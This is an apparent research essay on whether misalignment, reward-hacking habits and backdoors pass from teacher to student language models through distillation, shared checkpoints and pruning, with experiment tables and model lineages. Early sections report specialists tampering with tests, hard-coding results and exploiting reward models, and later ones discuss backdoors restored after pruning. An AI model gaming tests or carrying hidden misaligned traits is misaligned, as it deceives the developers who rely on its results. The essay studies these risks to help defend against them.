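The reports give some idea of the habits a specialist might acquire. While training the software teacher, NVIDIA had to stop it from looking up the official solution to each problem. NVIDIA deleted later changes from the copy of the code that the model worked on and blocked every command that could have fetched them from the internet. NVIDIA also reports that larger models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model during training on human preferences. A better reward model reduced the problem, but many failures remained.

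The KwaiKAT Team similarly found that some successful solutions to programming tasks had hard-coded the expected results or tampered with the tests, so it filtered out or down-weighted them. These precautions probably help, but they also show that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces bad habits often enough for developers to build defences against them.

Upstage argues that its distillation stage gives the student no opportunity for reward hacking, because the student only imitates the specialist and earns no reward for getting the task right. That is true of the distillation stage alone. But Upstage also says that the reward is "already implicit" in each specialist's probabilities, since reinforcement learning shaped them. Any cheating that a specialist learned through reinforcement learning would be implicit in those probabilities too.

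A student can also apply habits it learned from a specialist outside that specialist's domain. On a test of command-line tasks, the final Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 54.0, while its specialist for those tasks scored 50.0. Much of the improvement was in data science, and NVIDIA suspects that the student had learned something useful from the specialist for office work. An unwanted habit could spread the same way.

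### Misalignment through on-policy distillation

Askin and colleagues ran the experiment closest to these pipelines. Their results for Llama students trained on filtered text are described above. Their main comparison used three chat models and three training methods. For each model, they made twelve misaligned teachers, each fine-tuned on about 4,100 harmful answers from one subject (medicine, finance or sport) and one kind of task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing). Each student started from the same chat model as its teacher.

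The distillation prompts were 240 harmless requests on a wide range of topics, with about five answers to each. Another model first removed any of the teacher's answers that looked misaligned. One group of students was then fine-tuned on the remaining answers, and a second was trained to match the teacher's full probabilities on them. A third group was trained with NVIDIA's form of on-policy distillation. Every method used the same prompts and number of training steps, but the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each.

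The table gives the average share of answers that were harmful but coherent, over tests in all twelve combinations of subject and task.

| Model | Teacher | Student: teacher's text | Student: on-policy | Student: teacher's full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

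Students trained on the teacher's text reached a little over half of the teacher's rate. Students trained with on-policy distillation reached nearly four-fifths of it, although they saw none of the teacher's text and received only one number per token. The pattern was the same in all three model families.

The filter described earlier, which deletes the students' own harmful answers before each update, changed the final rates by less than one percentage point in every model. That fits the calculation above, in which each remaining token still moves the student toward the teacher.

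The teacher's scores also mattered more than the origin of the text. In one test with full probabilities, a Qwen teacher misaligned on medical tutoring supervised a student on text written by a different model, which was misaligned on sport summaries. The student gave harmful answers 51.7% of the time across four tests, almost the same as with the tutoring teacher's own text (52.8%). When the sport model was the teacher and the tutoring model wrote the text, the rate was only 12.8%. Using text from another model family also made little difference. A developer who inspects the training text in such a pipeline is therefore not inspecting the main source of the harmful answers.

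The topic of the prompts, however, had a large effect. In the same set of tests, on-policy distillation produced a rate of 67.2% when Llama students practised on everyday requests, but 24.5% when they practised on mathematics problems, about the same as training on the teacher's text. A harmful attitude probably has fewer chances to influence word choice in mathematics. In production, a specialist in chat or human preferences could therefore be a more likely source of broad misalignment than a specialist in mathematics, because it scores open-ended answers.

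These results don't establish that the shared starting point was responsible, because every student started from the same model as its teacher. Tang and colleagues' bear experiment also included unrelated students, and sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. A shared base probably matters more when specialists write the training text.

### How far production differs from the experiment

Askin and colleagues worked with models of 7 to 14 billion weights, while Nemotron 3.5 Super has 120 billion and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. They also trained rank-32 LoRA add-ons. In the number-list experiments, full fine-tuning passed on much less than LoRA did, so a developer who updates every weight might see weaker transfer than the table suggests.

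The difference in data volume points the other way. Each student in the experiment trained on at most 1,200 answers per pass for three passes, and no answer was longer than 256 tokens. The student for Nemotron 3.5 Super generated about 56,000 answers over its two stages of distillation, and each could be tens of thousands of tokens long.

The prompts also differ. Askin and colleagues kept their prompts separate from the harmful data that had corrupted the teacher, while NVIDIA sends each specialist prompts from the same environments it trained in. If a coding specialist has learned to cheat on a certain kind of programming task, it will score the student on that same kind of task, and the cheating may pass to the student openly.

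Finally, each student in the experiment had a single teacher, which the researchers had deliberately misaligned. In a production pipeline, an unwanted trait might be present in only one specialist out of ten and would probably be milder, and the other nine could counteract it. Askin and colleagues found some evidence for this when they gave misaligned students an aligned teacher. With full probabilities and harmless prompts, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen. Alignment transferred more completely than misalignment had, perhaps because these models had been through extensive safety training before the experiment.

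However, a specialist without a bad habit can correct that habit in the generalist only if it shows up in the answers the specialist scores. If the coding specialist's habit appears only in code, and every coding prompt goes to the coding specialist, the other nine will never score an answer that contains it.

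## Does a new model version share a starting point with the version that wrote its data?

Among models with published training details, a new version usually shares a pretrained checkpoint with the previous version, though the developer has often trained that checkpoint much further between versions. Developers say less about whether the older version wrote any of the new one's training data, and without such data a shared checkpoint can't help pass on a trait.

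### Four ways to start a new version

If version 1 picked up an unwanted trait during post-training, its base model doesn't have that trait. Whether version 2 ends up with it depends on which model the developer starts training from.

In a restart, the developer goes back to the base model that version 1 used and post-trains it again. The new model doesn't use version 1's weights, so the trait can return only through data. If version 1 wrote that data, teacher and student have exactly the same initialization, as in DeepSeek-R1's restart from V3-Base.

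In a continuation, the developer keeps training version 1's final weights. Version 2 then has the trait before it sees any new data, and no data filter can keep it out. At first, version 1's text has nothing to teach version 2 because the two models are identical. That changes once further training has moved version 2's weights by some small amount δ. A step of imitating version 1 now moves them by about −αJᵀJδ, where α is the step size and J is the table of derivatives from the one-step argument. The inner product of this step with −δ, the direction back to version 1, is

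α‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. So version 1's text tends to pull the model back toward version 1. A developer who is trying to train a bad habit out of a model could slow the work down by mixing in old answers, even harmless-looking ones.

With an extended base, the developer either pretrains version 1's base further or trains an earlier checkpoint differently, then post-trains the result. The trait isn't in the new weights. Version 1's text could still carry it, but the two models share only a common ancestor.

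A new version trained from scratch starts from new random weights. It can then pick up the earlier version's trait only through data, and hidden traits usually pass weakly through text between separately pretrained models.

The table places several models in these groups.

| New model | Starting weights | Type | Did the previous version write training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5, as for Composer 2 | restart or continuation | not disclosed |
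| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Olmo 3 Think 32B | continuation | the model trained on its own attempts |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | continuation or extended base | not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | V3 base | extended base | not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.1-Terminus base | extended base | specialists built on V3.2's own base did |
| Kimi K2.5 | K2 checkpoint from near the end of pretraining | extended base | yes |
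| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Nemotron 3 Super Base | extended base | other companies' models wrote the reasoning data |
| DeepSeek-V3 | new weights | fresh run | yes, in part |
| DeepSeek-V4 | apparently new weights | fresh run | not disclosed |

### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 from scratch, separately from DeepSeek-V2.5, the earlier model that wrote some of V3's data. V3 has 671 billion weights, compared with 236 billion in V2.5. According to DeepSeek's 2024 report on V3, V2.5 wrote answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them. DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1, so some of R1's non-reasoning examples may also have come from V2.5, which doesn't share R1's base.

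The next two versions extended the V3 base. In its model card for V3.1, DeepSeek says it built V3.1-Base by training "the original V3 base checkpoint" on 630 billion tokens of long texts and 209 billion tokens of even longer ones. It says these phases were 10 times and 3.3 times as large as the corresponding phases for V3. It's unclear whether the new phases replaced the old ones or followed them. If they replaced them, V3 and V3.1 diverged slightly before DeepSeek finished V3's base. Either way, the two versions share nearly all of their pretraining. In the card, DeepSeek doesn't name the models that wrote V3.1's post-training data.

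DeepSeek built V3.2 from a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, the last release of V3.1, and changed its attention mechanism, the part of the network that lets each token draw on earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek first trained only a new component that selects which earlier tokens to use, with everything else frozen, and then trained all the weights on 943.7 billion tokens.

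V3.2 then learned from specialists that DeepSeek had all built on the new V3.2 base, so the teachers and student share a checkpoint, whatever V3.1 contributed. DeepSeek also had agents based on various checkpoints answer search questions, and kept only the questions that all of them got wrong. These answers helped select difficult questions and weren't examples to imitate, so V3.2 would be unlikely to acquire a hidden trait from those checkpoints this way.

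V4 appears to have started training from random weights, though DeepSeek doesn't say so outright in describing the training schedule. *DeepSeek-V4* describes new architectures and sizes, and a schedule that starts with short texts and dense attention and covers 32 trillion tokens for Flash and 33 trillion for Pro, as one would expect if the model were trained from scratch. V4 did inherit V3's tokenizer, with a few added tokens, and DeepSeek built the new pretraining collection on top of V3's, but neither would give V4 a starting point in common with V3.2. DeepSeek doesn't identify the models that wrote the data for the specialists' initial fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether V3.2 was among them.

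### Kimi K2.5 learned from its predecessor's answers

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the only new version in the table whose developer reports both extending the previous version's base model and using that version's answers for training. K2 handles only text, while K2.5 also takes images and video. According to *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), Moonshot continued pretraining from "a near-end Kimi K2 checkpoint" for about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, then added stages of 500 billion and 200 billion tokens for longer texts. For fine-tuning, it collected candidate answers from K2, the reasoning model K2 Thinking and in-house expert models.

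NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*, a page for developers who want to use the model, describes the training as starting "atop Kimi-K2-Base". But Moonshot's own wording, "near-end", implies that K2.5 branched off from K2 shortly before K2's pretraining finished. In that case, the finished K2 base is close to K2.5's starting point but not identical to it.

The larger separation came from training after the split. Moonshot had pretrained K2 on 15 trillion tokens, and K2.5's base went through about as much training again after the split. Any trait that K2 acquired in post-training would be absent from that base, so K2.5 could only have picked it up from K2's answers. Moonshot prepared those answers with human annotation and several rounds of checking, but in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, mathematics solutions passed on misalignment despite filtering. The starting point of the in-house expert models is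 also unclear, so they may be closer to K2.5 than K2 is, or further away.

### Nemotron 3.5 Super inherits weights but little text

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes the starting point of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super in two ways. The introduction names Nemotron 3 Super, which could mean the finished assistant, while the pretraining section more specifically names Super 3 Base. The new model would inherit habits from the older model's post-training through its starting weights only if it began from the finished assistant, and the more specific description indicates that it did not.

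NVIDIA trained this base for another 1 trillion tokens to match the probabilities of a larger model, Ultra 3 Base. Later stages for Indian languages, long texts and software engineering brought the total to about 1.2 trillion. For the reasoning examples in fine-tuning, NVIDIA replaced the previous teacher with Moonshot's Kimi K3 for mathematics and science. It used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for proofs and GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, for competitive programming. It also updated its chat data with answers from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models.

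NVIDIA doesn't list Nemotron 3 Super among the models that wrote these examples. It does reuse problem sets and some other data from Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the source of the answers in that material isn't always clear. The old and new Super share a base, but we can infer little about hidden transmission from that here, because models from other families wrote most of the reasoning data.

### Composer and the ambiguity of "built on"

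A model's predecessor can also belong to another company. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its programming model Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said that Cursor had access to K2.5 through an authorized commercial partnership.

According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), Cursor continued pretraining K2.5 on mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor calls K2.5 its "base model", which leaves unclear which K2.5 checkpoint it started from. Moonshot announced the public release of the post-trained checkpoint. If Cursor started from that one, Composer 2's weights inherited K2.5's pretraining and post-training, including any traits K2.5 had. If the partnership gave Cursor an earlier checkpoint, Composer 2 inherited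 less of that training.

The choice also affects which later models could inherit a trait. If K2's answers had passed a hidden trait to K2.5 during fine-tuning, a Composer model built on the finished K2.5 would inherit it through the weights, even if Cursor never trained on K2's output. Checking Cursor's own training data would not reveal the source.

It is also unclear whether Composer 2.5 restarted from the original checkpoint or continued from Composer 2's final weights. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Composer 2.5 is built on the same open-source checkpoint as K2.5, and the newsletter *Model Drop* describes this as the same base used for Composer 2. These descriptions suggest a restart, but they don't clearly rule out continued training, since a model trained from Composer 2's final weights would also be built on K2.5. *Model Drop* adds that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic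 tasks as before. This doesn't establish that Composer 2 wrote answers for its successor, because a synthetic task in reinforcement learning supplies a problem for the model to attempt.

*Model Drop* also notes that Composer 2.5 has the same base architecture as Kimi K2.6. This doesn't establish that they share weights, since two models can have the same architecture but be pretrained separately. The shared-initialization condition can hold between models from different companies when both are built on the same open checkpoint. For example, if Cursor trained Composer on answers from another K2.5 derivative, teacher and student would have a common checkpoint.

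Cursor's model versions may not keep sharing a starting point. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is training new models from scratch on SpaceX hardware. If Composer 2.5 writes data for one of those models, the new model will learn from Composer 2.5's answers without starting from its weights.

### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

A new version can share a starting point with an older one even when their architectures differ. In a dense model, every token passes through the same weights. In a mixture of experts, such as DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 or Nemotron 3.5 Super, some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A developer can turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying the dense sub-network in each layer into every expert, a method called upcycling.

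If the copies are exact and the router's mixing weights sum to 1, the new model at first computes just what the old one did, whichever experts the router chooses. This lets the theorem's guarantee survive the change of architecture. Let U be the copying operation, and suppose a trait changes the dense model's weights by Δ. Making the same change in every copy gives UΔ, and it has the same effect on the mixture's outputs as Δ has on the dense model's. A mixture student that takes one small step toward the dense teacher's outputs therefore moves in a direction whose inner product with UΔ is

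α‖JΔ‖²

Here J contains the dense model's derivatives. This is the same nonnegative quantity as before, so the student moves toward its own version of the teacher's change.

Real upcycling usually involves more changes to the model. Alibaba made Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B in 2024 from the dense Qwen-1.8B, but it cut the dense sub-networks into smaller experts, added some randomness to the starting weights, and then trained the result further. The two models share an ancestor, but not the exact match that the calculation requires. In its model card, Alibaba names the dense starting model but doesn't say whether that model wrote any of the training data.

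### How far is too far from the common checkpoint?

When a new version's base is made by training the old base further, the teacher and student have both changed since they shared the same weights. As calculated earlier, how strongly the teacher's data pushes the student toward the trait then depends on the product of J<sub>S</sub>τ and J<sub>T</sub>τ. Here τ is the weight change that gave the teacher the trait, and J<sub>S</sub>τ and J<sub>T</sub>τ are its effects on the student's and the teacher's outputs that are unrelated to the trait.

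Suppose τ raises the teacher's log-probability for the number 384 by 0.10. If τ would have the same effect in the student, the product of the two effects is 0.010. If extra pretraining has reduced the student's effect to 0.06, the product is 0.006 and the pull toward the trait is 40% weaker. If the student's effect has changed sign, to −0.02, the product is −0.002 and imitation pushes the student slightly away from the trait.

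With many outputs, the sum stays positive as long as the *change* in τ's effect is smaller than the effect itself. Let *d* be the distance between the two models' weights, and suppose the derivatives change by at most *H* per unit of distance. Then the pull is certain to be positive while

*d* < ‖J<sub>T</sub>τ‖ / (*H*‖τ‖)

Past that distance, the pull may still be positive, but it is no longer guaranteed to be. The formula gives no practical cutoff because *H* would be very hard to measure in a model with a trillion weights. In the formula, the relevant distance is between teacher and student, so training either of them further can move them too far apart for the guarantee to hold.

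The number of extra tokens is a poor measure of this distance, because developers often use a very low learning rate when they extend a base. DeepSeek trained V3.2's base for 15,000 steps at a learning rate of 7.3 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the two gives about 0.11, a rough gauge of how far a weight could have moved. V4-Flash was trained on 32 trillion tokens, mostly in batches of 75.5 million, which makes about 424,000 steps. The learning rate was mostly 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, so the same calculation gives about 114. By this gauge, a full pretraining run allows roughly a thousand times as much movement as the extension from V3.1 to V3.2. Weights don't move in straight lines, so the real ratio could be quite different, but the V3.1 and V3.2 bases are probably much closer than the 943.7 billion extra tokens suggest.

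DeepSeek gave V3.1-Terminus and an experimental version of V3.2 identical post-training strategies, and human voters on a public comparison site rated them about equally. The similar ratings also suggest that the base changed little, since a large change would have made such a close match less likely, though they don't prove that the weights are similar.

Reinforcement learning can also change weights very little. At every training step for Composer 2, Cursor had to send updated weights to the machines that generated the model's attempts. Sending only the differences cut each transfer to a few gigabytes, for a model with about a trillion weights. Changes can add up over many steps, but the small transfers suggest why a version made by reinforcement learning alone could stay near its starting checkpoint.

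A base model that has been trained further resembles a later checkpoint of the same run, so the best experimental evidence comes from Tang and colleagues' grids of Pythia checkpoints. Transfer was helped by closeness in training, but this wasn't the main influence. The latest checkpoint in a grid had at most about twice as much training as the earliest. K2.5's base and K2's differ by roughly that ratio, so K2's text could plausibly still affect K2.5 more than text from an unrelated model would.

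The comparison is limited because each grid covers a single unbroken run of a small model. For K2.5, Moonshot added images, changed the data mixture and may have raised the learning rate again. Any of these changes could have moved the model further than ordinary training would.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

The companies with the most widely used closed models publish far less about starting weights. OpenAI sometimes names the model that a specialized version was built from, as in 2025, when it described GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 further optimized for programming. But in the GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI doesn't name the pretrained checkpoint or say whether an earlier GPT model shares it. Researchers have had to infer shared starting points, as Cloud and colleagues did when traits passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

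Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists broad sources of training data, including data Anthropic generated internally. It doesn't give either model's starting checkpoint or specify which Claude models, if any, wrote the internal data.

Google disclosed somewhat more in its 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. That rules out a continuation from an earlier Gemini and, on a natural reading, an extended base too. It leaves open whether earlier Gemini models wrote some of the training data. For the other two companies' main releases, these documents don't show whether a new version number means new post-training, an extended base or a fresh run.

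## Do small models cut from a larger one still share its starting point?

A small model cut from a larger one shares a pretrained checkpoint with it, but not in the exact sense the one-step theorem requires. The developer deletes part of the larger model, keeps the remaining weights, and trains the resulting student to match a teacher's probabilities. In most published cases, the teacher is the larger model itself. But the cut changes what the student computes, so the two models' outputs differ before training starts. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether hidden traits pass to a student made this way.

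### How prune-and-distill works

The standard recipe comes from NVIDIA's Minitron project, described in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first score every part they might remove. They run 1,024 samples of text through the model and record how strongly each neuron, attention head and embedding channel responds. An embedding channel is one of the few thousand numbers that pass from layer to layer for every token. To score a whole layer, they can remove it temporarily and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. They then delete the lowest-scoring parts and trim the tables of weights to match.

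A model works badly right after it is cut from a larger one. The researchers cut a model with 15 billion weights down to about 8 billion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities was 8.35 when they removed only layers, and 6.33 when they removed only neurons, heads and channels. A model of similar size with random weights started at 12.27.

The last step is therefore to retrain the cut model by logit distillation, with the uncut model as the teacher. After 1.8 billion tokens, the two mismatches had fallen to 0.49 and 0.37, while the model with random weights was still at 2.34. The finished 8B model needed 94 billion tokens of retraining, about a fortieth of what NVIDIA had used to train an earlier model of that size from scratch.

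*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how NVIDIA shrank a 12B model whose weights alone took up 22.9 GiB, slightly more than the memory of the graphics card it was meant to run on. NVIDIA repeatedly removed the layer whose removal changed the model's outputs least. It tried keeping 52, 54 or 56 layers. After a short retraining, average accuracy on reasoning tests was 44.9%, 47.4% and 51.5% respectively, so it kept 56.

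| | 12B parent | 9B student |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of all kinds | 62 | 56 |
| Attention layers | 6 | 4 |
| Embedding channels | 5,120 | 4,480 |
| Neurons in each feed-forward layer | 20,480 | 15,680 |

A feed-forward layer that survived kept 4,480/5,120 of its weights in one direction and 15,680/20,480 in the other, or about 67% overall.

NVIDIA made the cuts in two stages, retraining the model by distillation after each. It first removed layers and retrained on about 60 billion tokens. It then removed channels and neurons and retrained on another 50 billion tokens of short texts, 25 billion of longer ones and 1 billion of very long ones. Preference training and reinforcement learning then lowered some scores, so NVIDIA distilled the model again on 0.4 billion tokens to recover them. Finally, NVIDIA trained the model on human preferences and averaged the weights from before and after that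 round. Distillation took about 136 billion tokens in total, compared with 20 trillion for pretraining the parent.

If the 12B parent was also the teacher in the short distillation that followed reinforcement learning, that step could have brought back behaviors that the student's preference training had just reduced.

### Which checkpoint do developers cut?

NVIDIA pruned its post-trained 12B model to make a 9B reasoning model, and pruned the 12B base model to make a separate 9B base model. Each 9B student then learned from a teacher that was the same 12B checkpoint it was cut from.

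For the reasoning model, this means any bad habit from the parent's post-training was in the student's weights before distillation began. Retraining would then restore the habit along with everything else the cut had damaged. Distillation could add a new trait only if the teacher had been trained further than the checkpoint the developer cut, or had a different origin.

In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut down two base models from other companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, without access to the original pretraining data. The uncut models were poor teachers on NVIDIA's own data, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on about 100 billion tokens of it. They could then cut the student from either the fine-tuned model or the original, with similar results. When the student is cut from the original, the teacher is that same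 original model with some extra training, as in the theorem. However, the extra training was on curated general text, so there was little reason for the teacher to have picked up a harmful trait.

Meta cut Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, released in September 2024, from Llama 3.1 8B and, according to its announcement, trained them to match probabilities from both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Meta pretrained the 70B model separately, so that teacher shares no pretrained checkpoint with either student.

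The French company Mistral repeated the process three times for the models in *Ministral 3* (2026):

```
Mistral Small 3.1 Base (24B)
 └─ cut and retrain → 14B (40 layers, 5,120 channels)
      └─ cut and retrain → 8B (34 layers, 4,096 channels)
           └─ cut and retrain → 3B (26 layers, 3,072 channels)
```

Mistral Small 3.1 was the teacher at every stage, so the 3B model learned from a model three cuts earlier, not from the 8B model it was cut from. Mistral doesn't plainly state which version of Mistral Small 3.1 it used as the teacher for the released models. It names the base version as the starting point for the cuts, but in experiments with the 3B model, a post-trained teacher gave better results than a base teacher, especially in mathematics and code.

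If Mistral used the post-trained version of Mistral Small as the teacher, Ministral 3 is the closest match to the theorem among these models. The student would have started from weights without post-training, so any trait Mistral Small acquired in post-training could have reached it only through the teacher's probabilities. Mistral later fine-tuned the chat versions to match the probabilities of a different teacher, Mistral Medium 3, and doesn't say whether that model shares a checkpoint with Mistral Small.

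Other developers have since applied the recipe to different kinds of models. In *SlimQwen* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba cut a mixture-of-experts model from 80 billion weights to 23 billion. They dropped the last 12 of its 48 layers, reduced its channels from 2,048 to 1,536, and halved the number of experts in each layer from 512 to 256. They trained the student on 400 billion tokens, with the uncut model as its teacher. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish model made with the Minitron method, in which the student starts with the teacher's surviving weights and is trained only to match the teacher's probabilities.

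NVIDIA has since built small models that remain part of the larger one. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) introduced the method for a 12B model, and Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) extended it in *Star Elastic* to Nemotron Nano v3, a 30B reasoning model. They rank the model's parts by importance. The 12B version uses the highest-ranked parts, the 23B version uses those and some more, and the full version uses all of them. All three train together on about 160 billion tokens, with a copy of the original 30B model as the teacher.

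At the start of this training, the full version is an exact copy of its teacher. The smaller versions are not exact copies, but they share their weights with the full version. A trait that the 12B version picked up would therefore be stored in weights that the 23B and 30B versions also use.

| Small models | Cut from | Teacher during retraining | Teacher same as the cut checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
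| Minitron 8B and 4B | Nemotron-4 15B, base | the same model | yes |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B | Llama 3.1 8B, base | the same model, fine-tuned | yes, or nearly |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | one of the two |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B | 12B model after post-training | the same model | yes |
| Nemotron Nano 2 9B Base | 12B base | the same model | yes |
| Ministral 3 14B, 8B and 3B | Mistral Small 3.1 Base, in a chain | Mistral Small 3.1 | unclear |
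| SlimQwen 23B | Qwen3-Next 80B | the same model | apparently |
| Star Elastic 23B and 12B | Nemotron Nano v3 30B after post-training | the same model | yes |

### What a cut does to the one-step argument

Suppose a developer cuts a base model with weights θ<sub>0</sub>, and the teacher is the same base model after training on a trait moved it by Δ. If the student were an uncut copy, the only difference between the two models' outputs would be JΔ, the effect of the trait. The cut adds a second difference, *r*, which is the base model's outputs minus the freshly cut student's. One training step now moves the student by about

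αJ<sub>S</sub>ᵀ(*r* + J<sub>T</sub>Δ)

where J<sub>S</sub> and J<sub>T</sub> are the derivatives of the student's and the teacher's outputs. The student can follow the teacher's change only on the weights it still has, so let Δ<sub>k</sub> be the part of Δ that falls on those. The inner product of the step with Δ<sub>k</sub> is

α(J<sub>S</sub>Δ<sub>k</sub>) · *r* + α(J<sub>S</sub>Δ<sub>k</sub>) · (J<sub>T</sub>Δ)

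The first term comes from repairing the damage done by pruning. It can be positive or negative, and with mismatches as large as those in Minitron it could easily outweigh the second term, so the guarantee that the student never moves away from the teacher no longer holds.

But training a control student on the unmodified base model's outputs would make the same repair, so the first term cancels when we compare the two students. The second term remains, and it is a square only if the student kept every weight and every derivative.

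A network with three hidden units shows how much of the effect can survive. Each unit has one trainable weight, the input is 1, and all three weights start at 1. The unrelated output is 2*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + *h*<sub>3</sub> = 4, and the trait output is *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + *h*<sub>3</sub> = 3. Training the teacher on the trait raises each weight by 0.1, so its unrelated output rises to 4.4.

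Deleting the third unit from the student lowers its unrelated output to 3, which is 1.4 below the teacher's and 1.0 below the original network's. The table shows how one imitation step, with a step size of 0.1, changes each student's trait output.

| Student | Teacher | Gap in unrelated output | Rise in trait output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncut | with the trait | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Cut | with the trait | 1.4 | 0.42 |
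| Cut | without the trait | 1.0 | 0.30 |

Of the cut student's 0.42 rise, 0.30 comes from repairing the damage done by cutting, since the student gains that much even from a teacher without the trait. The other 0.12 is due to the trait and is three-quarters of what the uncut student gains.

The result depends on which unit the developer deletes. Suppose the trait output is −*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + 3*h*<sub>3</sub> instead, so that it relies mainly on the third unit. Training on the trait now changes the teacher's weights by −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and its unrelated output rises to 4.2. An uncut student's trait output rises by 0.04 after one step. If the third unit is deleted, the student's trait output ends up 0.02 lower than its control's, because its two remaining units together move the trait output in the wrong direction.

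In this network, deleting one unit leaves the derivatives for the other two unchanged, because each output is a sum over the units. In a language model, every layer after a cut receives different inputs, so its derivatives change. Some methods also alter the weights they keep. *SlimQwen* leaves half of the student's experts intact and forms the other half by averaging pairs of experts from the original. In *Ministral 3*, Mistral first rotates the embedding channels, which mixes them into new combinations, and then drops the least informative ones. Rotating two sets of changes in the same way leaves their inner product unchanged, so the rotation is less of a problem than it may seem.

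A student probably doesn't need to preserve most of this alignment, since very slight alignment was enough in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment. The repair term also shrinks quickly. Minitron's mismatch fell by more than 90% in the first 1.8 billion tokens, about 2% of the full retraining. After that, small differences such as a trait would make up more of what was left to learn.

Some evidence also suggests that the surviving weights remain useful after a severe cut. *SlimQwen* compared a cut student with a student of the same shape that started from random weights, training both on 120 billion tokens with the same teacher. The cut student averaged 73.5 on eight benchmarks, and the other averaged 61.7. These benchmarks measure knowledge and skills, though, and a trait could depend on parts of the model that contribute little to either.

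The inherited weights may matter less than this discussion implies, because all of these pipelines train on the teacher's probabilities, and a shared starting point gave no consistent advantage in Angela Tang and colleagues' bear experiments.

### Can a cut remove a trait?

Pruning could in principle remove an unwanted trait that the parent already has. Security researchers have tried this with backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed neurons that stayed mostly inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may rely on neurons that ordinary inputs rarely use. This worked against simple attacks on image and speech networks. But an attacker who anticipated the pruning could place the backdoor in neurons the network needed for its ordinary work, so the researchers also recommended fine-tuning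 on clean data.

Minitron also gives higher scores to neurons that respond strongly to ordinary text, so pruning a model just to shrink it could accidentally weaken a backdoor. More generally, what survives pruning depends on the text the developer uses for scoring. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that using English text to choose which experts to keep damages a model's Lithuanian. Similarly, a habit that appears only in programming tasks might not survive if the scoring text contained little code.

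Distillation from the larger model could restore a backdoor that pruning had removed. If the trigger never occurs in the retraining text, the student shouldn't learn the backdoor through ordinary imitation, because the teacher never displays it. But Dubiński and colleagues found that backdoors can pass between copies of one model through unrelated data. If this also happens between a pruned student and its parent, the backdoor could return even without the trigger in the text. No experiment has shown this, but it would be a particular problem for anyone relying on pruning as a defense.

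### The missing experiment

The closest existing test uses small digit classifiers. Brockers and colleagues gave students one hidden layer fewer than the teacher, or a different number of neurons in the first layer. Transmission still worked as long as the students had the teacher's output layers, but students with too few neurons did poorly. These students had the shape of a pruned model, but their hidden layers were newly initialized at random instead of inherited from the teacher. The test therefore shows that a change of shape needn't stop transmission, but it doesn't measure how much inherited weights would help.

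If output layers matter as much in language models, the kind of cut should matter too, because removing whole layers leaves the parent's output layer intact, while removing embedding channels trims it. The smallest Ministral 3 model changes the output layer further by using a single table of weights for both input and output, whereas the 8B and 14B models have separate tables.

Retraining might also create a connection between student and teacher that the weights alone don't provide. Brockers and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues got traits to pass between different architectures only after training the student to imitate the teacher. Every prune-and-distill student goes through this kind of training, on billions of tokens.

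A decisive experiment would have to separate these two effects, and most of the models for it are already public. NVIDIA has released two 4B base models cut from Llama 3.1 8B. One keeps all 32 layers but has fewer channels and neurons, and the other keeps everything except 16 of the layers. Researchers could give Llama 3.1 8B a preference for owls, have it write filtered number lists, and train four students on them:

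- an uncut copy of Llama 3.1 8B
- the 4B model with fewer channels and neurons
- the 4B model with fewer layers
- a 4B model that starts from random weights and then learns from Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities on the same 94 billion tokens as the two cut models

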